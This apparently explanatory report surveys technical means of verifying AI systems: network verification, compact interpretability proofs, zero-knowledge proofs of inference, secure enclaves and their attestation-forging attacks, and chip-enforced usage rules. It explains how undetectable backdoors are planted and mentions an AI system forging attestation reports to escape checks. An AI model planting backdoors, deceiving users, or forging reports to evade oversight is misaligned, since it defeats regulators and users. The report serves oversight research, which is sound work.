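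The bounds are looser than they need to be. Because x₁ − x₂ is always positive, y equals (x₁ − x₂) − x₁ = −x₂, and its true range is [−0.6, −0.4]. The interval calculation treats the two occurrences of x₁ as independent, so it combines a high value in one place with a low value in the other. If the network added 0.3 to y at the end, it would still be robust, with a true range of [−0.3, −0.1], but the intervals would give [−0.5, 0.1] and the proof would fail.

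This slack can grow exponentially with depth. For example, ignoring ReLUs for simplicity, one layer might compute the sum and difference of two numbers, and the next might halve the sum and difference of those results, which gives back the original numbers. If each number starts with a range 0.2 wide, the intervals are 0.4 wide after the first layer and still 0.4 wide after the second, although the true ranges are back to 0.2. Repeating this pair ten times, for 20 layers in total, makes the intervals 1,024 times too wide.

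Better verifiers keep a formula for each value in terms of the inputs, so x₁ drops out when its terms cancel. These formulas are exact until the verifier reaches a ReLU whose input z could be positive or negative. If z lies between −1 and 1, no single linear formula describes the output, so the verifier bounds it between 0 and (z + 1)/2. At z = 0 the upper bound is 0.5, although the true output is 0. The verifier can remove this slack by treating z ≥ 0 and z < 0 as separate cases, but 50 uncertain ReLUs could require 2⁵⁰ cases, so good tools split only where the bounds are too loose to finish the proof.

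### The largest verified networks

Tools for proving properties of neural networks compete every year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 of them in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN won the main track. It settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Two people built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months, with Anthropic's Claude doing the coding.

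The largest network in the competition was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The winner proved all 18 of its properties, which covered changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are much harder to verify, partly because they multiply uncertain quantities by each other. The competition's benchmark for transformers that classify images has two networks with at most 76,000 weights each, which its designers kept shallow and narrow. The winner proved 123 of the 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 but gave ten wrong answers on other problems. A false claim of robustness would be hard to catch on this benchmark, because the designers had removed the cases where a standard attack found a counterexample.

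Making a network provably robust also reduces its accuracy. One benchmark used networks trained to make proofs easier, on small photographs in ten classes. One network classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and the verifier proved it both correct and robust on 66.0% when each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, could change by up to 2. For a network trained for changes of up to 8, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

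Proving robustness at one photograph doesn't establish robustness at others, or show that the network's original answer was right. Some networks have more useful specifications. The competition includes 45 small networks that advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision, each with 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation. Because there are so few inputs, engineers can state requirements that cover whole ranges of situations. The best tools settled all 186 problems, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

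Recipients have to trust these verifiers, which are not proof checkers. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, on a benchmark whose designers had hidden counterexamples in the networks. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require proofs that a separate program can check. Many verifiers also model the network as using exact real numbers, although it runs on rounded ones. A network very close to changing its answer may therefore be robust in the verifier's model but not on the chip.

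### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

A verifier like α,β-CROWN works from a network's weights, without an explanation of the method the network uses. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out that method from the weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding the method would make proofs shorter.

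Researchers trained 151 very small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time. A transformer assigns a weight, called attention, to each part of its input. All 151 networks gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller integer, then copied the number that received the most.

The theorem to prove was a lower bound on the network's accuracy over all possible inputs. There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, lists of four numbers, so a computer can try them all. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that used different amounts of understanding of the network and avoided most of that work. One strategy relies on attention producing a weighted average of what it copies. To prove that the network answers 20 for the list 5, 20, 12, 9, it is enough to check simpler lists made from the same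 numbers, such as 5, 20, 5, 9 and 12, 20, 12, 9. Each simpler list covers many others.

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler lists | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid most combinations of three numbers as well | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also replace two parts of the network with simple approximations | about 2 million | 61.0% |
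| The same approximations, with a cruder limit on their error | about 4 million | 0.0003% |

Shorter proofs required more understanding and usually gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of the same length, those based on explanations that fit a particular network more closely gave better guarantees. A proof is therefore a strict test of an explanation, because leaving out something important weakens the guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this purpose and cites follow-up work from 2024 and 2025.

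The last row of the table shows the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks. Real weights contain many small irregularities that follow no pattern anyone can describe. In practice they mostly cancel out, but, as in the interval problem, a proof has to assume that they all push in the worst direction, and the assumed error can become orders of magnitude larger than the real one. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel, and suggest that researchers might have to settle for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case proofs. Nobody seems to have produced a compact proof about a language model that people use.

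### Turning a network into code

Tegmark and Omohundro propose turning what a network has learned into verified code. Their plan avoids this problem because nobody would have to show that the code behaved exactly like the network it replaced.

Suppose a small network has learned to add binary numbers one digit at a time. Its internal state turns out to fall into two clusters, which correspond to "carry 0" and "carry 1". From digits a and b and carry c, the extracted program computes an output digit s and a new carry c′. The program is correct if

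a + b + c = s + 2c′

in all eight cases, and a person can check them in a minute.

*Opening the AI black box* (2024), from Tegmark's group, describes MIPS, a system that automatically extracts the algorithm a neural network has learned and writes it in Python. MIPS succeeded on 32 of 62 simple tasks that a small network could learn. GPT-4, which wrote programs without looking inside any network, solved 30. The researchers call their work a modest first step.

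Later experiments have gone further with parts of large models. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026), a language model is given examples of what one attention head responds to and writes Python programs that might reproduce the pattern. An attention head is a component that determines which earlier words matter. The researchers could replace a substantial fraction of a model's heads with the best programs without changing that model's behaviour much. *Weights to Code* (2026) starts instead from a transformer designed to make readable programs easier to extract.

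This work has not produced a verified replacement for a language model. The Python programs are the best fit to a set of examples, and the rest of the model is still a neural network. Even if the whole model were converted to code, verifying it would require a specification. Addition can be specified in one line, but summarising a report or translating a poem cannot, and those are the kinds of tasks people use neural networks for.

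### Proving which model ran

A different kind of proof has reached models of commercial size. A customer who pays for a large model has no direct way to tell whether the company ran a cheaper one. A zero-knowledge proof of inference can settle this without revealing the weights. ("Inference" means running a trained model, and "zero-knowledge" means that the proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true.) It works like this:

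1. The company publishes a commitment to the weights W, a short string that it can't later match to different weights.
2. The customer sends a prompt x. The company runs the model with random numbers r that it did not choose, and gets the output y.
3. The company computes a proof that y = F(W, x, r), where F is the exact procedure for running the model.
4. The customer checks the proof against the commitment, without seeing W.

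Checking is much cheaper than running the model because one can test a large calculation at a random point. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying matrices. Suppose the company claims that

(1 2; 3 4) × (5 6; 7 8) = (19 22; 43 50),

where a semicolon separates the rows. The customer picks a random vector, say (1, 10), and multiplies both sides by it. On the left, the second matrix turns (1, 10) into (65, 87), and the first turns that into (239, 543). The right side also gives (239, 543). If the company had written 51 in place of 50, the right side would have given 553. For matrices with n rows and columns, this takes about n² steps where ordinary multiplication takes n³. Modern systems use a more elaborate version, in which the prover reduces a claim about each layer's output to a claim about its input, working back from the answer to the prompt.

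These proofs have a small, calculable chance of error, unlike proofs in Lean. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), the chance is about 2⁻¹⁰³. The system does arithmetic modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion, so it treats 5 and 5 plus that prime as the same number, and a dishonest company could exploit this. Solberg therefore proved limits on every quantity in the calculation, so that none overflows and wraps around.

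Early systems were extremely slow. *NanoZK* (2026) lists 67 minutes for one that proved a single run of a model the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a later system, zkLLM, at about six and a half minutes for a model with 7 billion weights. The leading systems of late 2026 handle much larger ones:

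| System | Model | Proving speed | Cost relative to running the model | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one GPU | 41 to 50 times | No |
| FlashProve (Anthropic) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion | about 111 tokens a second on one GPU, in batches | 71 to 93 times | Yes |

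The FlashProve figure comes from *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) and measures something slightly different, so the two ratios are only roughly comparable. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the next token (a word or part of a word) after a given text, whereas a Sable proof covers the whole reply. A Sable proof costs about 6.4 cents in GPU time but takes up 135 megabytes, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the model's weights. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for auditing models whose weights are already public.

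Both systems prove facts about an integer version of the model. Ordinary models use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so the results can depend on the order in which the chip adds them and F would not be a well-defined function. A company that wants to prove its answers has to serve the integer version, which is not quite the same model. On a standard text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the usual version 86% of the time.

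Song would let companies keep their ordinary arithmetic and prove only a random sample of the computation, within a tolerance for rounding. If half of the computation is wrong, the probability that 105 samples all miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a company that tries 2⁶⁴ times has only about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of passing. But at the default setting, the proof does not rule out that a company skipped slightly less than half of the computation. Lowering this limit to 10% takes more than six times as many samples. Song has tested full proofs on a model with 0.6 billion weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also checks a random selection of layers, and has handled a model with 70 billion weights in a single run.

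The specification y = F(W, x, r) is short and exact, which is why this works at such a scale. It contains no requirement on y. If the committed model lies or gives instructions for a poison, the proof is just as valid. Nor does it show that the company ran nothing else that day. It is useful for a rule such as "use only the model that the regulator tested", and then the protection depends on the tests. (Secure hardware can provide cheaper evidence of which model ran, if people trust the chip's maker.)

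### Proofs about training

A regulator might also want proof of how a company trained a model. Proving a whole training run takes far more computation than proving one answer, because the proof has to cover every update to the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a modest image classifier. Training a language model takes many thousands of steps on a much larger network.

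Liang and colleagues describe a way for a company to prove its model's test score without revealing the weights. The auditor chooses the test questions only after the company has committed to its finished weights, so the company can't tune the model to them. The auditor can also choose what to measure, such as how reliably the model refuses dangerous requests. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, but this is the sum of benchmarks of separate components, not the time for a complete proof.

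This is probably the most practical way to prove something about a large model's behaviour today. It removes the need to trust the company's own report of a test. It still covers only the inputs tested, so a model that misbehaves only in response to a secret phrase will pass unless the auditor happens to use that phrase.

### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how a dishonest trainer can take any classifier and add a hidden part that checks the fine details of the input for a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the trainer wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. Someone who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to see any difference, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

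An inspector with access to the weights might notice the hidden part. But for one training method, which uses randomly chosen features of the data, the paper constructs a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with the weights and the training data. The trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers. Both results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions, and the second has not been extended to every kind of network.

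Requiring a proof seems like a good defense against backdoors, since the recipient doesn't have to find them. For example, the rule might be that a small change to an input must never change the classifier's answer. A backdoored classifier breaks this rule, so no valid proof exists and a correct checker will always reject it.

But the same theorem limits how many clean classifiers could satisfy the rule. If a program could quickly find the required proof from a clean classifier's weights, it would also be an efficient test for backdoors, because it would never find a proof for a backdoored classifier. No such test exists for the random-feature method, so the program must fail on nearly all clean classifiers too. The rule would therefore reject almost every classifier trained with that method, whether or not it had a backdoor.

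Honest trainers could train differently, so that proofs are easier to find, and accept the loss of accuracy seen in the competition's networks. Or they could prove that they followed the training algorithm with publicly chosen random numbers, which would rule out this backdoor because it depends on tampered ones. At 15 minutes per training step, such a proof is practical only for small models. A proof of inference wouldn't rule out the backdoor, because a company can commit to backdoored weights as easily as to clean ones.

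### Why "does not deceive" has no formal statement

For a language model, the trigger could be a phrase and the bad behaviour could be a lie. The rule would then have to be something like "this model does not deceive its users", which no one can yet express as a property of the model's weights.

Requiring every sentence in a model's output to be true, for every prompt, is the wrong way to specify that the model doesn't deceive, because a model that repeats an error from its training data is mistaken rather than deceptive. The requirement also needs a formal definition of truth for ordinary sentences, and therefore a world model that covers everything people talk about.

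A second attempt would require that the model never assert a sentence it represents internally as false. This requires a definition of "represents as false" as a function of the numbers inside the network. Gross and colleagues could give that kind of definition for networks that pick the largest of four numbers, but nobody has one precise and complete enough to use in a theorem about a large language model.

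Even this would allow some deception. Suppose an AI sales assistant writes that no previous owner of a car has reported a fault, and its internal state includes the fact that the only previous owner never drove it. The sentence is true and the assistant represents it as true, but the buyer forms a false belief. To forbid this, the specification would have to describe what a listener will conclude.

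One benchmark in the verification competition shows how far formal methods are from handling meaning. It uses sentences in which a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The specification defines a box around the numbers for several rewordings of a sentence, and requires a small classifier to give the same answer everywhere in the box. The box is meant to represent sentences with the same meaning, but other rewordings may fall outside it, and some points inside it may not have that meaning. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers still have no adequate mathematical model of changes in meaning, and that formal verification works only for small networks, though it predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of weights.

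An action such as a payment is much easier to specify than a sentence, since it has an amount, a recipient and a date. Some developers therefore require an AI agent to prove that each action meets a contract, rather than trying to prove properties of the model's weights.

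## Secure enclaves and remote attestation

A zero-knowledge proof can show which model produced an answer, but it takes far more computation than running the model. A secure enclave can provide similar evidence with much less computation. The server runs the model in the ordinary way, and the chip signs a statement about the software it started. Anyone who relies on that statement has to trust the chip's maker and assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

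Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise patients' records. The model's developer rents a cloud server with an Intel or AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU. The hospital doesn't want the cloud company to read the records, and the developer doesn't want the company to copy the model's weights. Both want to know that the server runs the software they agreed on. Chipmakers call this use of enclaves confidential computing. In this case, the enclave consists of a confidential virtual machine, which works like a separate computer with its own operating system, and the GPU assigned to it.

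### From a factory key to a signed report

The evidence depends on a unique secret key that Nvidia burns into the fuses of each GPU at the factory. Nvidia also issues a certificate for the matching public key. Nvidia keeps most of the design secret, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how the H100 uses the secret key. Only one small security processor inside the GPU can read the key. Intel's and AMD's processors work similarly, according to Edgeless Systems, which sells confidential-computing software.

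When the GPU starts, a program built permanently into the chip checks Nvidia's signature on the first piece of firmware before running it. That piece checks the next, and so on, which keeps out firmware that Nvidia never approved. The GPU also computes a hash of each piece before running it, to record exactly which version ran. This is called measured boot. A hash is a short string that changes completely if a single bit of the software changes, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

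The processor hashes the contents of the virtual machine too. A common method keeps one running value, m. Before a new piece of software c starts, the hardware replaces

m with H(m, H(c)),

where H is the hash function. The final value depends on every piece and on their order. If someone loads a rogue program first and the approved software afterwards, m comes out wrong, and the rogue program can't repair it, because that would mean finding an input that hashes to a chosen result. In the hospital's case, the approved software contains the hash of the agreed weights and refuses to load any others, so m also identifies the model.

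While the virtual machine runs, the processor encrypts everything it writes to main memory with a key that stays inside the processor. The cloud company's software can normally read all of a server's memory, but here it can read only encrypted data. The GPU holds the weights unencrypted in memory inside its package and blocks access from outside. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading all of the roughly 4.2 million positions through which a server controls its GPU. With protection on, 99.78% returned zero. Another 1,042 still returned data, and Nvidia does not publicly document what they do.

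Before sending any records, the hospital's computer sends a new random number. The processor and the GPU each return an attestation report containing its hashes and this number, signed with a key whose certificates lead back to the manufacturer. An attacker can't pass off an old report as new because it contains a different number.

The verifying software traces the GPU's certificates back to Nvidia, uses an Nvidia service to check whether any have been revoked, and compares the 64 measurements in the GPU's report with values that Nvidia publishes. It also compares the hash in the processor's report with the hash of the agreed build. Both reports matter because the virtual machine controls the GPU. Intel offers a service that checks the processor's evidence, forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia, and returns one combined result.

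If everything matches, the hospital sends the records. The developer can use the same check to protect the weights, storing them encrypted and releasing the key only to a server with the right report. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes such a system. Key release is an enforcement point because a server with the wrong software can't decrypt the weights.

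### What a matching hash establishes

If the hardware is sound, a matching report establishes that a genuine chip started exactly this build. It contains no information about what the build does, so a program that has a serious bug or sends every record to an unauthorized party can still produce a matching report. To find out what the software does, someone has to read the source code, compile it and confirm that the result has the reported hash.

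Attestation can provide evidence of what a particular machine is running, which proofs do not. If a device's owner replaced seL4 with another kernel, anyone who requested an attestation report would see the change. A remote regulator could likewise confirm the hash of a proof checker and then rely on the checker's decisions about other programs.

The attestation report also describes only the software's state at startup. If an attacker later uses a bug to take over the program, the hash stays the same.

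The attestation report also doesn't show which machine is at the other end of the connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could let the customer check a genuine server and then receive the customer's data on a different, compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this attack. The flaw affected real services, including the one Meta uses to run AI features on WhatsApp messages.

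### AI services and attested tests

Companies that promise not to read their users' messages now want to offer AI features that are too demanding for a phone. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) write that technology companies present enclaves on their servers, also called trusted execution environments (TEEs), as the solution. They doubt that enclaves solve the problem. End-to-end encryption gives users a mathematical guarantee that the company can't read a message in transit, whereas an enclave's guarantee depends on hardware in the company's own building.

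Cloud companies also rent out confidential machines for AI. In May 2025, Google announced machines with protected H100 GPUs for training and running models, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk. Large models need several GPUs at once. Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that when eight GPUs of the H100's generation work together, the traffic between them is unencrypted. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts it.

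Enclaves could also certify safety tests. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes using them so that auditors and users can verify a model's results without seeing the model or exposing sensitive data. An audit of this kind could work as follows:

1. The developer sends the encrypted weights to an enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted test questions.
2. Each releases the decryption key only after checking that the enclave runs the agreed scoring program.
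3. The enclave runs the test and signs the score, along with the hashes of the weights, the questions and the scoring program.

Neither side sees the other's secrets. A hospital that later receives an attestation report with the same weights hash knows that it is using the tested model. As with a zero-knowledge proof of a test score, the certificate's value depends on the quality of the test. *Attestable Audits* acknowledges that the method also depends on the hardware suppliers.

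### Four attacks for under $1,000 each

Since 2025, several research groups have broken the processor enclaves that these services rely on. Intel has two kinds, SGX for individual programs and TDX for whole virtual machines. AMD's SEV-SNP also protects virtual machines. Four of the attacks use a small device attached to the server's memory and assume that the attacker also controls the server's software. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory.

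| Attack | Disclosed | Enclaves affected | What failed | Reported equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Secrecy and integrity of protected memory | $50 |
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Secrecy of Intel's attestation keys | Up to $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Secrecy of Intel's attestation keys and of keys inside an AMD virtual machine | Under $1,000 |
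| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Integrity of protected memory; truth of Intel TDX reports | $159 |

The cost of WireTap comes from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), which gives a range of $50 to $1,000 for the two DDR4 attacks. Before these attacks, defenders of enclaves could argue that tapping a server's memory took a specialised laboratory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000, but they built their own equipment from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons.

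TEE.fail did the most damage to attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from an Intel machine that was fully up to date and had Intel's highest trust status. With it, they could sign a report with any contents for software running on any unprotected computer. One compromised machine can therefore undermine reports that seem to come from others.

They defeated the Nvidia GPU's attestation without breaking the GPU itself. Using forged Intel reports, they presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as if it came from theirs. In the hospital's case, both reports would pass every check even though the records were unprotected on a machine that the attacker could read. Gu and colleagues make the same point more generally, that anyone who compromises the virtual machine has effectively undermined the GPU's protection too.

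In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged an attestation report by a different method. The report came from a virtual machine they controlled but contained the hash of a trusted one. Its signature was valid because the genuine chip had signed it. They have published the designs for their device.

Two other attacks on AMD processors need no physical access. In *Mior* (2026), the software that manages a server's virtual machines could read and change protected memory or forge valid attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracts a secret seed from one generation of AMD's server chips. Each attestation key is derived from this seed and the firmware's version number, so anyone with the seed can sign as if the chip ran the latest, fully repaired firmware.

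### The vendors' position and the available fixes

Intel and AMD reply that they never promised to stop physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope. Intel (2025) takes the same position on the DDR4 attacks, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) extends it to DDR5. Intel adds that customers should understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected.

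Nvidia's position is less clear. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal and mention devices that tap main memory. But Nvidia leaves the encryption of that memory to Intel and AMD, whose threat models exclude such devices. A customer who read only Nvidia's white paper could reasonably think the whole system protected against them. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reports that Nvidia acknowledged the TEE.fail findings and was preparing a statement.

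Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, rejects Intel and AMD's defence that physical attacks are outside their threat models, because enclaves are supposed to protect against attackers with physical access. Both companies had stated this exclusion years earlier. But the promise to customers is that even the cloud company can't read their data, and a cloud company has physical access to every server it owns.

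The underlying weakness is in the memory encryption. In current Intel and AMD servers, the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, and the processor can't detect whether memory holds the latest value or an old one. Nvidia avoids both problems on the link between processor and GPU by changing the encryption with each message. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers also resisted these attacks, but they could protect at most 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up the stronger design so that it could protect up to a terabyte, which a server for large AI models needs.

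Fixes since then have been partial. SecurityWeek reported that the chipmakers released software fixes for BadRAM, a 2024 attack on AMD's enclaves that used $10 of equipment. KU Leuven reported that Battering RAM, an attack from the same team, showed that the hardware was still exposed. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that no update can change how current processors encrypt memory, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) also concludes that a real fix requires new hardware.

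Intel recommends an optional mode that checks memory integrity and helps against Battering RAM. Under DDRop, this mode protects other people's virtual machines from tampering, but attackers can still forge the report for a virtual machine of their own. The mode is therefore much more helpful to the hospital, whose main worry is someone else getting into its virtual machine, than to a regulator.

### When the owner is the party under inspection

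In AI compliance, a regulator takes the hospital's place, and an AI company that has agreed to run only approved models on its own servers takes the cloud company's. The AI company could cheat without breaking into anyone's enclave, by running an unapproved model and sending the regulator a report with the approved hash. Both TEE.fail and DDRop make this possible on Intel hardware.

De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, supply-chain tampering and legal compulsion among the ways an attacker might get brief access to a server. The AI company already has access through its own engineers, for as long as it likes. The assumption that access is hard to get is reasonable for a guarded cloud data centre but false here.

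Some blockchain services had already made this mistake by letting anyone add a machine, wherever it was, as long as it had a valid attestation report. One of them, BuilderNet, uses TDX in assembling transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars a month. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could see users' transactions in advance and profit from them without being detected.

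Several of these services responded by checking where the hardware is. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation formally endorse the machines it looks after, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) aims to assure customers that a virtual machine runs in a known data centre. A stricter version uses a list of individual processors known to be in safe places and refuses all others. These measures suit the hospital, which can choose a cloud company with good guards and no motive to cheat. The regulator can't rely on an endorsement by the AI company, so the approved servers would have to be in a building that someone else controls, or at least guards.

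Sealed enclosures that erase their keys when opened would address the problem more directly. The memory inside a GPU's package already has some of this protection. Gu and colleagues note that reaching it means cutting into the package, with a high chance of destroying the chip, and vendors also treat such attacks as out of scope. The four attacks exploited the processor's main memory, which sits in removable modules. An enclosure would have to cover the whole server, which would make failed parts harder to replace.

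Inspections are easier to start with, but they catch only widespread tampering. Suppose a company has 10,000 servers and an inspector opens 300 at random. If the company has fitted devices to 100 of them, the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it has fitted only one, the chance is 3%, but one machine is enough to steal a key. The company can also remove the device before the inspector arrives, and the stolen key will still work.

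A list of processors would make a single stolen key less useful. If each server must sign its reports with its own processor's key, a company faking reports for a thousand servers needs a thousand keys, and a key used to report more work than one server could do will stand out. But this may only slow the company down. According to the account Schneier quotes, TEE.fail takes three minutes. If the attack required nothing more, a thousand machines would take about 50 hours.

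The regulator could also keep a server of its own, rerun a random sample of the company's prompts on the approved model, and check that the answers match. This check doesn't depend on any secret inside the company's chips, but it does require the company to record its prompts and random numbers honestly, and it has to allow for small rounding differences between machines. It would expose a company that regularly served a different model, but not one that ran an unapproved model and kept the work out of its records.

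Attestation still makes cheating harder. A company that ignores a written rule can call it an oversight, but one that fits devices to its servers and forges signatures has committed fraud, and several employees probably know about it. That may deter a company that fears prosecution and whistleblowers, but it is unlikely to deter a government that checks its own compliance with a treaty.

Enclaves may be more useful when the suspected cheat is an AI system running on the server. Such a system can't attach a device to the memory, so it would need a human accomplice for the four physical attacks. But if it gained control of the software managing the server, it might be able to forge the report by itself with one of the two software attacks on AMD's chips.

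## AI chips that enforce usage rules

Attestation can show a regulator what software a server is running, but the owner can still run something else. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that enclaves can therefore help verify how a company has used its hardware but can't stop the company from breaking a rule. Several groups have proposed building the rules into the AI chips themselves.

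### Location checks

The simplest proposal measures how quickly a chip answers. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its own secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the answer takes t milliseconds to come back, the chip's distance from the server is therefore at most

150 × t km.

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a chip's answer after 4 milliseconds. The chip must be within 600 km, so it can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 km away. An answer from Hainan would take at least 13 milliseconds, and longer in practice, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light.

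A chip's owner can delay its reply to a server, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't speed the reply up. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining the delays from several servers to estimate the chip's position. The estimate may not be precise enough near a border. Satellites could help there, though owners would probably have to install antennas.

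The test locates the chip's key rather than the chip itself. If someone extracts the key and copies it to a computer in Singapore, that computer will pass while the chip works elsewhere. The test also doesn't identify the user. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and those chips will pass any test that they are in Malaysia.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using the attestation keys already in advanced AI chips and updating the firmware to make the measurement automatic and secure.

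### Licences that run out

A location check only produces information. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes offline licensing, which makes a chip stop working when its licence runs out. For example, a regulator might sign a licence that allows one particular chip to perform 10²¹ operations. The chip checks the signature, confirms that it hasn't used this licence before, and counts down as it works. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the licence lasts 11.6 days. The owner then needs another licence, which a smuggler would have trouble getting. Counting operations also means the chip doesn't need a clock, which an owner might set back.

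The design needs three security features, which the paper describes as relatively common:

- The chip runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed.
- It refuses to go back to older firmware, which would not ask for a licence.
- It has protected memory that keeps the record of used licences when the power is off.

The paper estimated that existing chips with these features could support licensing within a year. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) casts doubt on whether the protection against older firmware in Nvidia's H100 is strong enough, so licensing might have to wait for new chips. An attacker can also load altered firmware and disturb the chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks the firmware's signature. On a chip without protection against this, the check can wrongly succeed. The 2024 paper argues that such attacks might need expensive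 equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on the thousands of chips that a large training run needs.

### The FlexHEG design

Location checks and licences each enforce one kind of rule. In reports commissioned by ARIA, Petrie and Aarne propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), hardware whose rules people can change later. A sealed enclosure would hold the AI chip and a small guarantee processor that checks what the chip does.

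In the most secure version, all data and instructions reach the chip through a component called an interlock, which the guarantee processor can monitor or control. The guarantee processor doesn't have to trust the chip's inner workings, which is useful because chipmakers keep most of them secret. It can also encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure, and so decide which other chips can use it. A group of chips would start work as follows:

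1. The operator declares which chips will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the chips on its list, or asks an outside authority for them. The authority can refuse, or limit the time and the amount of traffic.
3. Each guarantee processor picks a random session key, encrypts it for the approved recipients and sends it to them.
4. The recipients use the session key to decrypt the data that follows.

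Encrypting the traffic within a group of chips would enforce a "fixed set", a limit on which chips may work together, because a chip outside the group couldn't read the data it receives. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other GPUs would take computing work equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity.

The guarantee processor accepts a new rule only if enough parties from an agreed list have approved it. Different kinds of change can require different approvals, and an update can change the approval procedure itself. This arrangement resembles the meta-contracts of the 2023 proposal, and nobody has settled its details. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers a related scheme, in which several signatories must approve a training run before it starts. It found no prototype and leaves open what to do when a signatory doesn't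 respond.

### Opening the box

One design for the enclosure has a mesh of fine conductors in its walls. Sensors measure the mesh's electrical resistance, and a battery keeps them running when the power is off. If someone drills through the wall, the resistance changes and the device erases its secret keys.

Erasing the keys protects the owner's data and stops an intruder from signing false reports. However, it could leave a working chip that no longer enforces any rules, which is what a cheating owner wants. If the chip must enforce rules on future use, Petrie and Aarne want tampering to disable it permanently. Charged capacitors could send a destructive voltage through the chip. Petrie and Aarne also consider nanothermite, a reactive material that would burn out critical parts. If inspectors only need to check past use, an enclosure that reveals tampering is enough.

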